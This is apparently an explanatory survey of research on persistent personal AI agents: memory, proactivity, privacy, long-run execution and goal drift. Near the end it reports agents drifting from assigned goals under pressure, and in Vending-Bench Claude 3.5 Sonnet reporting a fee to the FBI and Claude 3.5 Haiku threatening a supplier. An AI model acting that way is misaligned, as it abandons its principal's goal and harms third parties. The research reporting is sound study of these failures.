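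Coco tries to learn when to make suggestions to each user. It treats a dismissed suggestion as a sign that it should have stayed silent. When the user later gets stuck or asks for help, it treats its earlier silence as a mistake. It then revises its own instructions or retrains a small part of its model.

Shao and colleagues first tested this on recordings of computer tasks. Another model decided when each of four imaginary users would want help. Before adapting, the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3.5 caught 17% of those moments and gave false alarms at 5% of the others. After revising its instructions, it caught 49% but gave false alarms at 25%. Its average F1 score rose from 0.19 to 0.48, though the gain was very uneven.

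| Imaginary user | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Automation first | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Eager, hands-on | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Learning-oriented | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Reserved | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Adapting did not improve Coco's performance for the learning-oriented user, who wants help only when stuck. Coco mainly learned to speak up more for people who like being helped.

The researchers then had ten people use Coco on their own computers for a week. Its average F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six of the ten received no suggestion they found helpful on the first day, but all six did later. One of the researchers also used Coco and examined what it had learned. By the second day, it had a rule that a visible "TODO" often meant help was welcome. By the fifth day, it had learned to offer help when the user was filling in a "TODO" but not scrolling through the document.

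This is encouraging, but the score could rise without Coco improving. The study counted a missed chance only when a participant asked Coco for help directly. Suppose a participant welcomes two suggestions, dismisses four and makes eight requests. The F1 score is 4 / (4 + 4 + 8), or 0.25. If the participant then stops making requests, the score doubles to 0.5 even though the suggestions are the same. The study had ten participants and no comparison group, so it can't rule this out.

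### Requests that arrive in pieces

Even when users ask for help, they rarely give all the relevant details at once. Someone might ask for a cheaper internet plan on Monday, mention on Tuesday that they work from home, and add on Thursday that they are moving in March.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how models perform when a user gives instructions gradually. They split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving math problems into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39% compared with receiving everything at once. The best attempts were only somewhat worse, but results became far less consistent. Models tended to assume the missing details, give a full answer too early, and stick to it when later messages contradicted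 it.

When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, most of the loss disappeared, so splitting the instructions had done little damage to them. This suggests that the harness could reduce the loss by gathering everything the user has said about a large job into one fresh request before starting it, leaving out the model's earlier attempts.

The models in that study are now old, and the drop may be larger or smaller for current ones. But models were still guessing as of June 2026. Some tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* contain a contradiction that only the user can resolve, and the agent can ask a simulated user questions. On tasks that required asking, Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.0% and GPT-5.5 had 43.1%.

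### What simulated users cannot show

A simulated user costs little, can answer questions indefinitely and has goals that the researchers know exactly. Knowing the goals helps researchers test whether agents notice problems that users miss. In the student recordings, a person who overlooks a higher internet bill never asks about it, so researchers using that data would count the moment as one when no help was needed. In a simulation, they can include the bill on purpose and count every agent that misses it.

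But simulated users don't behave much like people over time. Tang and colleagues compared the gaps between students' requests to language models with the gaps when a model decided at the same moments whether to ask. The students asked in bursts separated by long silences. The standard deviation of their gaps was more than eight times the average gap, compared with 1.4 times for the model. An agent tuned on the model's timing would predict requests that are much too evenly spaced.

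Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user doesn't capture tiredness, mood, multitasking, or differences in how much people trust an assistant. Some people accept proposals without checking them, while others refuse anything that arrives at a bad moment. The assistants kept the same ranking when the researchers changed the model playing the user. That makes the comparison between assistants more believable, but it doesn't show that real people's responses to Claude would be acceptances 78% of the time. A simulated user also isn't bothered by unwanted interruptions, although it can reject an offer. How much interruptions bother real users determines whether they keep the feature switched on.

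### The privacy cost of watching

An agent has to observe more to time its actions better, but a screen shows far more than the agent needs. Over a week it may show bank balances, medical results, passwords and private arguments, and much of this concerns other people. A colleague who sends a confidential message has agreed to the user reading it, but probably not to software taking a screenshot of it every second and summarizing it.

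Tang and colleagues recorded students' screens with software that blocked sensitive applications such as banking. A model then searched the screenshots for names, phone numbers, email addresses and passwords, and participants could review the screenshots and delete any of them. These steps protect participants fairly well but protect their correspondents less, because the participant makes the final decision. The researchers also note that the filtering may have removed certain kinds of activity from the data, so an agent trained on it may be worst at judging the most sensitive moments.

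One way to protect privacy is to keep the processing on the user's own machine. Coco's observing model ran on a single high-end graphics card, and the screenshots and memory stayed with the participants. The researchers received only counts of welcomed suggestions, dismissed suggestions and requests. But many laptops and phones can't run such a model alongside other programs, and in the simulated phone tests, the small models that are easiest to run locally were also much less successful. Nathani and colleagues suggest combining a small local observer with a larger cloud model that runs only after the user accepts a proposal, though they haven't tested this. Some private information would still leave the device then, and the user would need to know what.

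Muse and dots use isolated cloud machines instead. Isolation makes it harder for one user's data to reach another user, but the company still holds the data, and the user has to rely on its access rules.

Neither approach solves the problem of handling other people's information. A local agent can still turn a friend's message about an illness into a lasting note without the friend knowing. Shao and colleagues warn that the same technology could be used for surveillance, and call for explicit consent that users can withdraw and for ways to inspect and delete what the agent has learned. These controls belong to the user, so the friend still depends on the user to delete the note.

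Collecting less data would protect both the user and the people who message them. In the simulated phone tests, the assistant receives a record of the user's actions and the contents of apps, but no screenshots. An agent handling the internet bill could go further and read only messages from the provider. It would then miss a cheaper offer that a friend mentioned in a chat, but that seems acceptable if it leaves the friend's other messages unread.

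## Experiments on memory across sessions

An agent can notice that November's internet bill is higher only if it has October's figure, which the model can't keep by itself. Engineers have five main ways to carry such information into later sessions.

| Method | What the system stores | When the model receives it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context | the full transcript | on every call | the model overlooks the right fact or picks a similar one |
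| Compaction | a summary in place of older text | on every later call | the summary leaves out a detail |
| Notes in files | whatever the agent chose to record | when a session starts or the agent opens the file | the agent records the wrong thing or never opens the file |
| Retrieval | separate entries in a searchable store | when a search matches the current request | the search returns an outdated entry, or one about another person or project |
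| Changed weights | new values for some of the model's parameters | on every call, without using context space | learning one thing damages another, and nobody can look up a single fact |

According to *PersistBench* (2026), many products put everything they have stored about the user into every new prompt. This removes the risk that a search will miss a relevant memory, but it creates two other problems, which the benchmark tests. A memory from one part of the user's life can affect an unrelated task, as when a note about a divorce changes the wording of a work email. Memories can also make the model more likely to tell the user what they want to hear.

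### Overriding an old preference

Suppose a user says in January that they work from home and need an internet speed of at least 500 megabits per second. In March they say they are back in the office and the cheapest plan will do. In May the agent finds a 100-megabit plan for $35. It should suggest the plan, even though it is slower than the user required in January.

With the full transcript, the model has both messages in order and can work out that the later one counts. A summary that the agent rewrites after each session will probably keep only the March preference. A fact store with one entry for each kind of fact replaces the old minimum speed. Retrieval is riskier. It usually converts each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then returns the entries closest to the request. A statement and its correction are about the same subject, so they are usually close together,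 and the January message may even rank higher because it mentions speed. A preference in the model's weights stays there until someone trains the model again.

In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested changes like this by checking what agents did. In one group of tasks, a simulated customer agrees on a refund in one session and revises the amount in another, and the agent later has to pay it. The correct amount appears only in the earlier sessions, and agents without memory almost never succeeded. The table gives average success on updated facts across customer support, IT work and personal assistance.

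| Memory | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 100% | 97% | 93% |
| Fact store | 90% | 97% | 91% |
| Retrieval by similarity | 72% | 58% | 48% |

The newer Claude Sonnet 5 had the same weakness on the customer support tasks. It succeeded 75% of the time with retrieval and every time with the other three methods. Adding retrieval to a fact store made the store perform worse, because the search returned values that the store had already replaced.

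Full transcripts look best here partly because each history had only four to six sessions. They also cost about twice as much per session as the fact store, and the gap would widen as the history grew. The fact store's quality depended heavily on how it picked out facts. When Mishra and Mishra replaced hand-written rules with a general language model, success on IT tasks that needed several facts fell from 100% to 40%.

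Overwriting an entry can also delete information that still applies. If the March message had been about the plan for the user's mother, an agent with a single entry for internet preferences would have erased the user's own requirement. Recording the person each fact concerns, the date and the original message would help the agent avoid this and let it undo a mistaken update.

### What happens as the context fills

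Keeping everything in the context avoids having to decide what to save, but models tend to become less accurate as the context grows. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on contexts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and the median loss of accuracy was 10.4 percentage points. Many models also made up more answers about things that weren't in the documents. GLM 4.5 Air did so 12% of the time with the longer context, up from 3% with the shorter one.

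*CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn new material from their context and apply it, found a steeper fall. Most models solved about 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens and 5% to 10% with contexts above 32,000. However, longer contexts also contain more to learn, so length may not be the cause.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested the effects of text length and competing information separately by adding different kinds of text around the same fact. With neutral filler, four of five models kept an accuracy of at least 97% up to 4,000 tokens, and one of them did so up to 32,000. A single sentence giving a competing value for the same item made the loss of accuracy 9 to 110 times as large. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than those used in consumer agents, so the size of the effect may be different in those agents.

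If the pattern does carry over, an agent's own records are a difficult kind of context. A year of internet bills, for example, contains twelve plausible answers to what the user pays. The harness might get better results by supplying only the last two, even if all twelve would fit in the context window.

Separate memory stores have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues describe a test in which reliability fell as irrelevant sessions accumulated, well before the store was close to full. In another test, seven memory systems averaged 27.9% on questions about histories with many competing facts, and they did worse as facts changed over time.

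### Summaries and lessons that wear out

During compaction, the summariser has to guess what later steps will need. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites an experiment by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of facts and silently dropped constraints on the agent's behaviour. Losing a constraint can be worse than losing a fact such as a cancellation fee, which the agent can look up again. An agent that has lost the instruction to ask before ordering has no reason to check for it. A harness can guard against this by storing constraints separately and adding them back after every compaction.

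Small losses can add up when an agent's context is compacted repeatedly. If each round kept a random 95% of the details, about 60% would remain after ten rounds. A good summariser drops unimportant details first, but it can't always identify them.

Agents can also write general lessons from their experience. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that these lessons often help at first and later do harm. They gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 visual puzzles that it had already solved without memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it could solve only about half of the same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one, which suggests that the repeated rewriting caused the decline.

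Stronger models didn't escape the problem when they managed their own memory over a longer series of puzzles.

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Best accuracy with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 5 still did better than without memory, but the other three had lost all their gains or more. Zhang and colleagues trace the decline to lessons that combine unrelated problems, leave out when they apply, or fit a few examples too closely. For example, after one good switch, an agent might conclude that new customers get better prices, and later move the user away from a provider that rewards loyalty.

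Rewritten summaries did succeed in the refund tests, but they covered only a few sessions and recorded specific facts, while the puzzle lessons had to generalise and were revised hundreds of times. In the puzzle experiments, agents that could keep the original records were about twice as accurate as agents that had to turn everything into lessons. A persistent agent should probably keep the originals too, and use its summaries as an index to them. The store will keep growing, however, so the agent still needs a way to find the right record.

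### Tests of recall, updating and abstention

LongMemEval became one of the standard tests of memory in chat assistants. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes it as a set of 500 questions about long conversation histories. Some questions concern a detail from one session, while others require combining information from several sessions, working out when something was true, or using the latest version of a fact that changed. The test also measures abstention by including questions about things the user never mentioned. For example, if the user never discussed a cancellation fee, the assistant should say it doesn't know the amount.

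The test is less informative now because its histories run from 115,000 to 1.5 million tokens, and some models can fit the shorter ones in their context windows. *Memanto* (2026) notes that as context windows grow, scores depend more on the model's reasoning and less on the memory system. Newer tests are stricter. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), for example, requires an assistant to combine information from several sessions and leave outdated facts out of its answer.

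*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses much longer histories, of up to 115 million tokens. Its 451 questions cover what an agent should have learned from hundreds of earlier tasks on particular websites, such as how a page changes after a click or which errors recur. Some questions contain a false assumption that the agent has to notice. Without the history, the best model tested answered 14.1% of the ordinary questions correctly.

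| Memory system | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strongest standard retrieval system | 48.5% |
| Retrieval with separate stores for observations, events and strategy notes | 57.8% |
| Codex, a programming agent, searching the records as files | 69.3% |
| Programming agent with added instructions and search tools | 72.5% |

Searching the files worked best but was slow. Codex took about three minutes per question and the version with added tools took about two, while the retrieval system with separate stores took under half a minute. A delay of two or three minutes may be acceptable for an overnight check of bills, but not in a conversation.

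Agents can fail even when they have the right evidence. When Wu and colleagues gave Codex the right records, it correctly answered about 90% of the ordinary questions but only 52% of those about recurring errors. The test covers knowledge of websites, so a score of 72.5% doesn't measure how often such a system would remember a user's preferences.

### Remembering a fact and acting on it

A question such as "What size television did the user buy?" specifies the information the model has to find. A request to buy a stand doesn't mention the television, so the agent has to infer that the earlier purchase is relevant.

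*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 701 tasks in which later sessions depend on earlier ones. In the shopping tasks, an agent makes six purchases that have to suit one another. In the travel tasks, people join a group trip one at a time and ask for things like a hotel with a better rating than an earlier traveler's. Systems that do almost perfectly on older recall tests did badly on these tasks.

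The experiments compared the full history with nine memory and retrieval systems, using one small OpenAI model throughout. With the full history, the agent got 58% of the individual purchases right but completed 1% of the shopping tasks. With the added systems, it completed none. No agent completed a travel task. Memory helped more with long web searches, where a single session could exceed 120,000 tokens. Success rose from 6% with the full history to 28% with a simple keyword search of past sessions. The models are old, so current agents would probably do better, but the comparison suggests that a separate memory is most useful once the history is too long for the model to use well.

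Agents may also ignore a memory they have retrieved. In Mishra and Mishra's early refund tests and the equivalent tests for IT and personal assistance, retrieval supplied the correct updated value 55 times, but GPT-4.1 mini acted on it only 30 times. The actual number of times it did so may be a little higher, because the automatic check sometimes missed values the agent had reformatted. A test that only checked retrieval would have counted all 55 as successes.

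Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on only 75% of the updated refund tasks even with full transcripts. It quoted the right amounts but declined to pay some of them and asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the new amount was the customer's own word. The test counted this as a failure, though a shop might well prefer it. For a persistent agent, the source of a memory matters as well as its content, particularly if the memory came from a stranger's email.

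### When notes hurt and reminders help

Two experiments seem to have conflicting results on whether memory helps an agent during a long task. As part of a larger study of reliability, *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten open-weight models a scratchpad. It never improved their average score on tasks that would take a person more than half an hour, and the study classed six of the ten as worse off. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent reminders from a second model and reported gains on two benchmarks.

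| | Scratchpad | Reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the notes | the working agent | a second model, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| What the working agent receives | all its notes, on every turn | a short reminder, or nothing |
| Cost to the working agent | steps to write notes, and context space | a little context space |
| Working agents | ten open-weight models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 |

Writing a note to the scratchpad used one of a limited number of steps, and the harness resent every note on every turn. Notes totalling 1,000 tokens would add 50,000 input tokens over 50 turns, and each run had a budget of 120,000. The ordinary history was also still in the context, so many notes may have repeated what the model already had.

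The study counted six of the ten models as worse, but only four had clear losses, the largest being Kimi K2.5's fall from 85 to 71 out of 100. Three other models each lost about three points, and the study counted two of them as worse and one as unchanged. Still, none of the ten improved, which is fair evidence against this kind of scratchpad.

In the reminder experiment, the second model read the last eight messages after every step, updated its notes and decided whether to interrupt. In one case, a customer claimed to have Gold status with an airline, but the records showed otherwise. Working alone, the agent paid compensation based on the claim, but when the second model was running, the agent got a reminder to rely on the records.

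Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 37.6% to 45.9% on command-line tasks and from 55.0% to 61.8% on customer service tasks. Opus 4.6 gained only about 2.5 points on each. Of the 85 command-line tasks, Sonnet completed seven more than before and Opus two more, so much of Opus's gain on these tasks could be luck.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from memory. Wu and colleagues tried several versions on the customer service tasks, with Sonnet as the working agent.

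| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No second model | 55.0% |
| Second model, with its notes shown in full on every turn | 58.6% |
| Second model gives advice but keeps no notes | 60.8% |
| Second model keeps notes and chooses when to speak | 61.2% |
| Second model keeps notes and always speaks | 61.5% |

Success with and without notes differed by only one task out of 278. Most of the improvement may come from having a stronger model comment on a weaker one's work. The notes seemed to matter more in the airline tasks, where success was 78% with them and 62% without, but there were only 50 of those tasks. Reminders written by a smaller open-weight model slightly lowered performance before the model had special training and slightly raised it afterward.

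The experiments therefore don't contradict each other. Having an agent keep its own notes takes effort away from the task, while a capable second model can catch mistakes without using the agent's steps. Showing all the notes still beat having no second model, so a full set of notes isn't necessarily harmful if another model writes them well. Neither experiment tests memory across sessions, because both cover a single task. A note is much more useful to an agent that starts work in May with nothing from January than to one that still has the whole conversation in its context.

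### Can an agent learn on the job?

A human assistant gets better with practice. After a few months, they know which suppliers exaggerate and which emails can wait, even if nobody has written it down. Researchers call this ability continual learning, and they disagree about how far language models are from having it.

Dwarkesh Patel argues that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle. In a thread quoted in *dwarkesh patel on continual learning*, he says it is "genuinely hard to get normal humanlike labor out of LLMs". Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

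AI companies spend heavily on training models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. Patel (2025) argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such skills at work, and that if they won't, human-like AI is further away than the companies suggest. But the training can be useful even if models will soon learn at work. People who learn well on the job still benefit from school, and a model with no browser skills would make many serious mistakes while it learned.

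The opposing view is that the model itself doesn't have to change. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent whose weights stay fixed while it adds to and revises a library of skills. The same model behaves differently because it receives different instructions. Some people also expect longer contexts and regular retraining to provide most of what is missing.

In November, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues compared the two approaches directly in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026). They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, a series of related tasks in each of four settings, such as a single code repository or database. They scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier ones. Some versions of the model received records of past attempts in their context. In others, reinforcement learning adjusted a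 small set of added weights to make successful behaviour more likely.

| What changed between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights | 37.0% |
| Context | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Access to past records helped much more than updating the model's weights, which counts against the view that notes are a poor substitute for learning. Using both did slightly better than using records alone, under all four methods of choosing which records to keep. The training method also mattered, as another way of updating the weights lowered the average to 27.1% when used alone.

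Changing the weights also affected the agent's habits. With only past records, the agent spent less time looking things up again, but it began to skip checks that the new task needed. In the database tasks, it increasingly submitted answers without running a query first. When the weights were trained as well, the agent resumed much of the checking. On a task that involved splitting an electricity bill among roommates, the agent with records alone succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts and rarely checked the payment requests it had sent. With both records and training, it succeeded in all 16 and checked the requests almost half the time. This gives Patel's side some support, because the agent got information from the records but didn't learn from them when to be careful.

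Learning was much easier in this experiment than it would be for a personal agent. The model made 16 attempts at a time, and a program graded every one. A user's agent can't switch internet provider 16 times and compare the results, and the user may never discover that a better plan existed. Without reliable feedback, either method could reinforce a mistake.

Gwern (2025), in *Guardian Angels*, proposes going further by training a model on one person until it imitates their values and preferences. He argues that prompting a model with fixed weights won't be enough. He also expects the personally trained model to be safer, because it would treat only one person as its user and would be harder for a stranger to direct. He has no experiment to support the proposal, and he rates his overall argument as "possible".

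Personal weights would also make it harder to handle a user's change of mind. A user can read and delete a note that says "at least 500 megabits", but can't find the same preference once training has spread it across millions of parameters. Chen and colleagues consider weights the hardest form of memory to inspect or correct. Preferences that change are therefore safer in a store the user can edit, while weights seem better suited to general habits, such as checking that a payment request went to the right person.

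## Experiments on planning and keeping to a goal in long runs

Even an agent that remembers everything its user has said still has to plan what to do, execute the plan, and revise it when something unexpected happens. The job with the internet bill needs all three. The user gets the same bad result whichever one fails, so some researchers test them separately.

### Following a plan that someone else supplies

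In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a task that required no planning. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words served as the plan and the dictionary contained all the necessary knowledge, so any mistake was one of execution.

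Of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main test, all but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models completed many more turns before making a mistake than smaller ones did, although the task needed no extra knowledge and most of the smaller ones could do a single step just as well.

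A small gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of run a model can complete. By the compounding formula, if accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, the length of run that the model completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. A test made up of single steps would show an improvement of only 0.9 percentage points.

Accuracy per step fell as the run went on, possibly because the context was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. With a correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. The more errors the history contained, the worse they did, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Increasing model size didn't prevent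 it. A likely cause is that training teaches a model to produce a plausible continuation, and another mistake is a plausible continuation of a text full of mistakes.

The result was different for reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate on turn 100 whether the earlier turns were all wrong or all correct. One possible reason is that their training rewards correct answers more than plausible continuations. Another is that the harness deletes the working from earlier turns, so each turn depends less on the ones before it.

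Reasoning also helped models do more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Answering directly, DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. All of these models are now old.

Other remedies were less dependable. When the researchers told models to recheck the total on every turn, some Gemma3 models improved at first but filled their context windows sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Deleting older turns helped more, but only because the latest total contained everything needed for the next step. An agent comparing internet plans couldn't delete the contract it had just read, because it would still need the terms for the comparison.

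Self-conditioning may also affect ordinary agents. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three more realistic tests and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the test, looked like self-conditioning. In one of these failures, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, because an agent may repeat a failed action only because it has no better idea.

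### When tasks get longer

Khanal and colleagues, who ran the scratchpad experiment on memory within a task, also measured how success changes with task length when the agent has to make its own plan. Their 396 tasks cover software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need: up to five minutes, five to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and more than two hours. Ten open-weight models each attempted every task three times.

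| Model | Short | Medium | Long | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 96.0% | 78.8% | 79.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 59.6% | 44.4% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
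| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 52.5% | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 12.1% | 12.1% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 9.1% | 2.0% | 8.1% |

GLM-4.5 Air came first on short tasks and fourth on very long ones. Its lead on short tasks was well within the margin of error, but its 28-point fall exceeded that margin. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were only a point apart on short tasks and 20 points apart on very long ones, so a short test would have been little help in choosing between them for a long job.

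Performance fell much more on software tasks than on document tasks. On a score that gives credit for completed parts, the average for software tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest, while the average for document tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of actions an agent must take. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length may need 15 to 25. GLM-4.5 Air's main weakness was web research, which an agent must do to find a cheaper internet plan. On tasks longer than half an hour, it completed 91% of document tasks but only 50% of web tasks.

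Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent, but eight of the ten models did better than a calculation assuming independence predicts. In one example, they treat a long task as four short ones in a row, which predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, for Qwen3 30B. The model achieved 22%. The same calculation predicts 30% for Mistral Small, which achieved 63%.

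Gradual accumulation of errors may not always be the main cause of failure. On very long tasks, 25% of GLM-4.5 Air's attempts ended before it had completed the first part, compared with 1% on short tasks. These early endings would account for about three quarters of its failures on very long tasks.

The study also reports that two of the best models, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, had "meltdowns" most often, in 19% and 13% of very long runs. It detects a meltdown from a rise in the variety of tools an agent uses over five calls. At the study's threshold, four different tools in five calls are enough to count, and an agent stuck repeating one call would never count. The measure may therefore count energetic work as well as confusion.

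### Splitting a job and taking votes

Khanal and colleagues recommend dividing long tasks into short ones. They estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on very long tasks from 79.8% to 92.9%, which is its success rate on short tasks. That assumes the whole job is no harder than one of its parts. If a job has four parts and all of them must succeed, the chance of success is 0.929⁴, or 74%, which is lower than the 79.8% for the undivided job. The benefit comes from checking each part and repeating it if it failed. With a perfect check and one independent retry per part, the chance rises to (1 − 0.071²)⁴, or 98%.

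*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this approach to an extreme with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks require 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. In earlier tests, reasoning models that had to produce the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, and beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

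Meyerson and colleagues used separate model calls for every move. Each call received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were too long or had the wrong format, because these were wrong more often. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't use extended reasoning, the system completed the puzzle without an error.

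To see why voting is so powerful, suppose each answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. If an answer needs a lead of k votes, the right one wins with probability

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p at 0.999 and k at 3, voting cuts the error rate from one in a thousand moves to about one in a billion. This raises the chance of a perfect run from almost zero to 99.9%. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the total number of moves. But the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves in each call, because two long answers rarely match exactly.

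Voting selects an answer by agreement, without checking whether it is correct. It therefore works only on steps where the system can tell whether two answers are the same, the right answer is more common than any wrong one, and errors are mostly independent. The puzzle meets these conditions well. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. They also supplied the strategy, and because they knew the correct answer to every move, they could measure the error rate before starting.

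Sinha and colleagues tried majority voting on their running totals, but it helped only slightly. This may be because all the votes came from the same history, so a mistake in it could skew every vote.

An agent could read a cancellation fee from a contract by voting across several model calls, then check the winning figure against the text. Voting couldn't settle whether the user would accept a slower connection, because ten calls to the same model may make the same wrong guess, and their agreement would make it look more reliable than it is.

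### Departures from the assigned goal

An agent can carry out every step competently and still gradually stop pursuing the goal its user set. Researchers measure this goal drift by assigning an agent a goal, pressuring it to pursue a competing one, and tracking how far its actions depart from the assigned goal.

In 2025, Arike and colleagues built a stock-trading simulation to test whether agents keep to their goal. In one example, an agent is told to maximise a fund's profit but receives news items and stakeholder messages urging it to reduce emissions, and it can't do both. Several agents drifted from their goal, and the results suggested that this was mainly because they continued patterns already in their context.

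Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and measured drift as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

where A is the money in investments that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in investments that serve the competing goal, and T is the total budget. If $70 out of $100 serves the assigned goal and $30 the competing one, drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.3. An agent that corrects all its investments returns to zero.

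GPT-4o mini drifted from its goal under pressure, but the newer models barely drifted over 30 steps. Newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, with instructions that still gave the original goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally drifted further. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

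A similar handover can happen to a persistent agent when its provider installs a new model and keeps the old history. The new model might do well in its own tests and still carry on its predecessor's bad habits. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen, because it used one drifted history and ten runs per test, and newer models have since replaced those it tested.

Another experiment more closely resembles a user changing their mind. After the models had spent 15 steps maximising profit, the researchers edited the instructions to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Sonnet with reasoning usually switched. A harness that edits a stored preference may therefore also need to notify the model of the change.

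Some apparent drift came from misunderstanding the instructions. GPT-5-mini often left money in old investments that conflicted with the goal, but it stopped doing so when the instructions stated that the budget included investments it already held. But in a longer test where the goal changed partway through, several models invested new money correctly and failed to sell the old investments, even with the clearer instructions. For a user, the equivalent might be an agent that looks for cheaper subscriptions but never cancels the existing ones.

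The drift score doesn't measure whether the assigned goal was a good one. In a second simulation, the agent had to give insured patients priority in an emergency room, while messages and patient deaths pressured it to treat the sickest first. An agent that switched to treating the sickest first would score badly, though many people would prefer that behavior. The effect of inheriting another agent's history also differed greatly between this simulation and the stock market one, so a good score in one setting is weak evidence about another.

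### Running a vending machine for a year

Simulated businesses test planning, execution and revision together. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent had to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and have a second agent restock the machine. These tasks are not difficult on a single day, but a run could last for months of simulated time. Each model had five runs.

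Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Runs often started to go wrong when a model treated an order as delivered on the morning it was due, although the goods came later that day. The restocking failed, and the model looked for an elaborate explanation instead of waiting.

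In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and eventually gave the supplier one second to pay compensation. In another run, o3-mini began writing its tool calls as ordinary text and took no effective action for about 1,300 messages.
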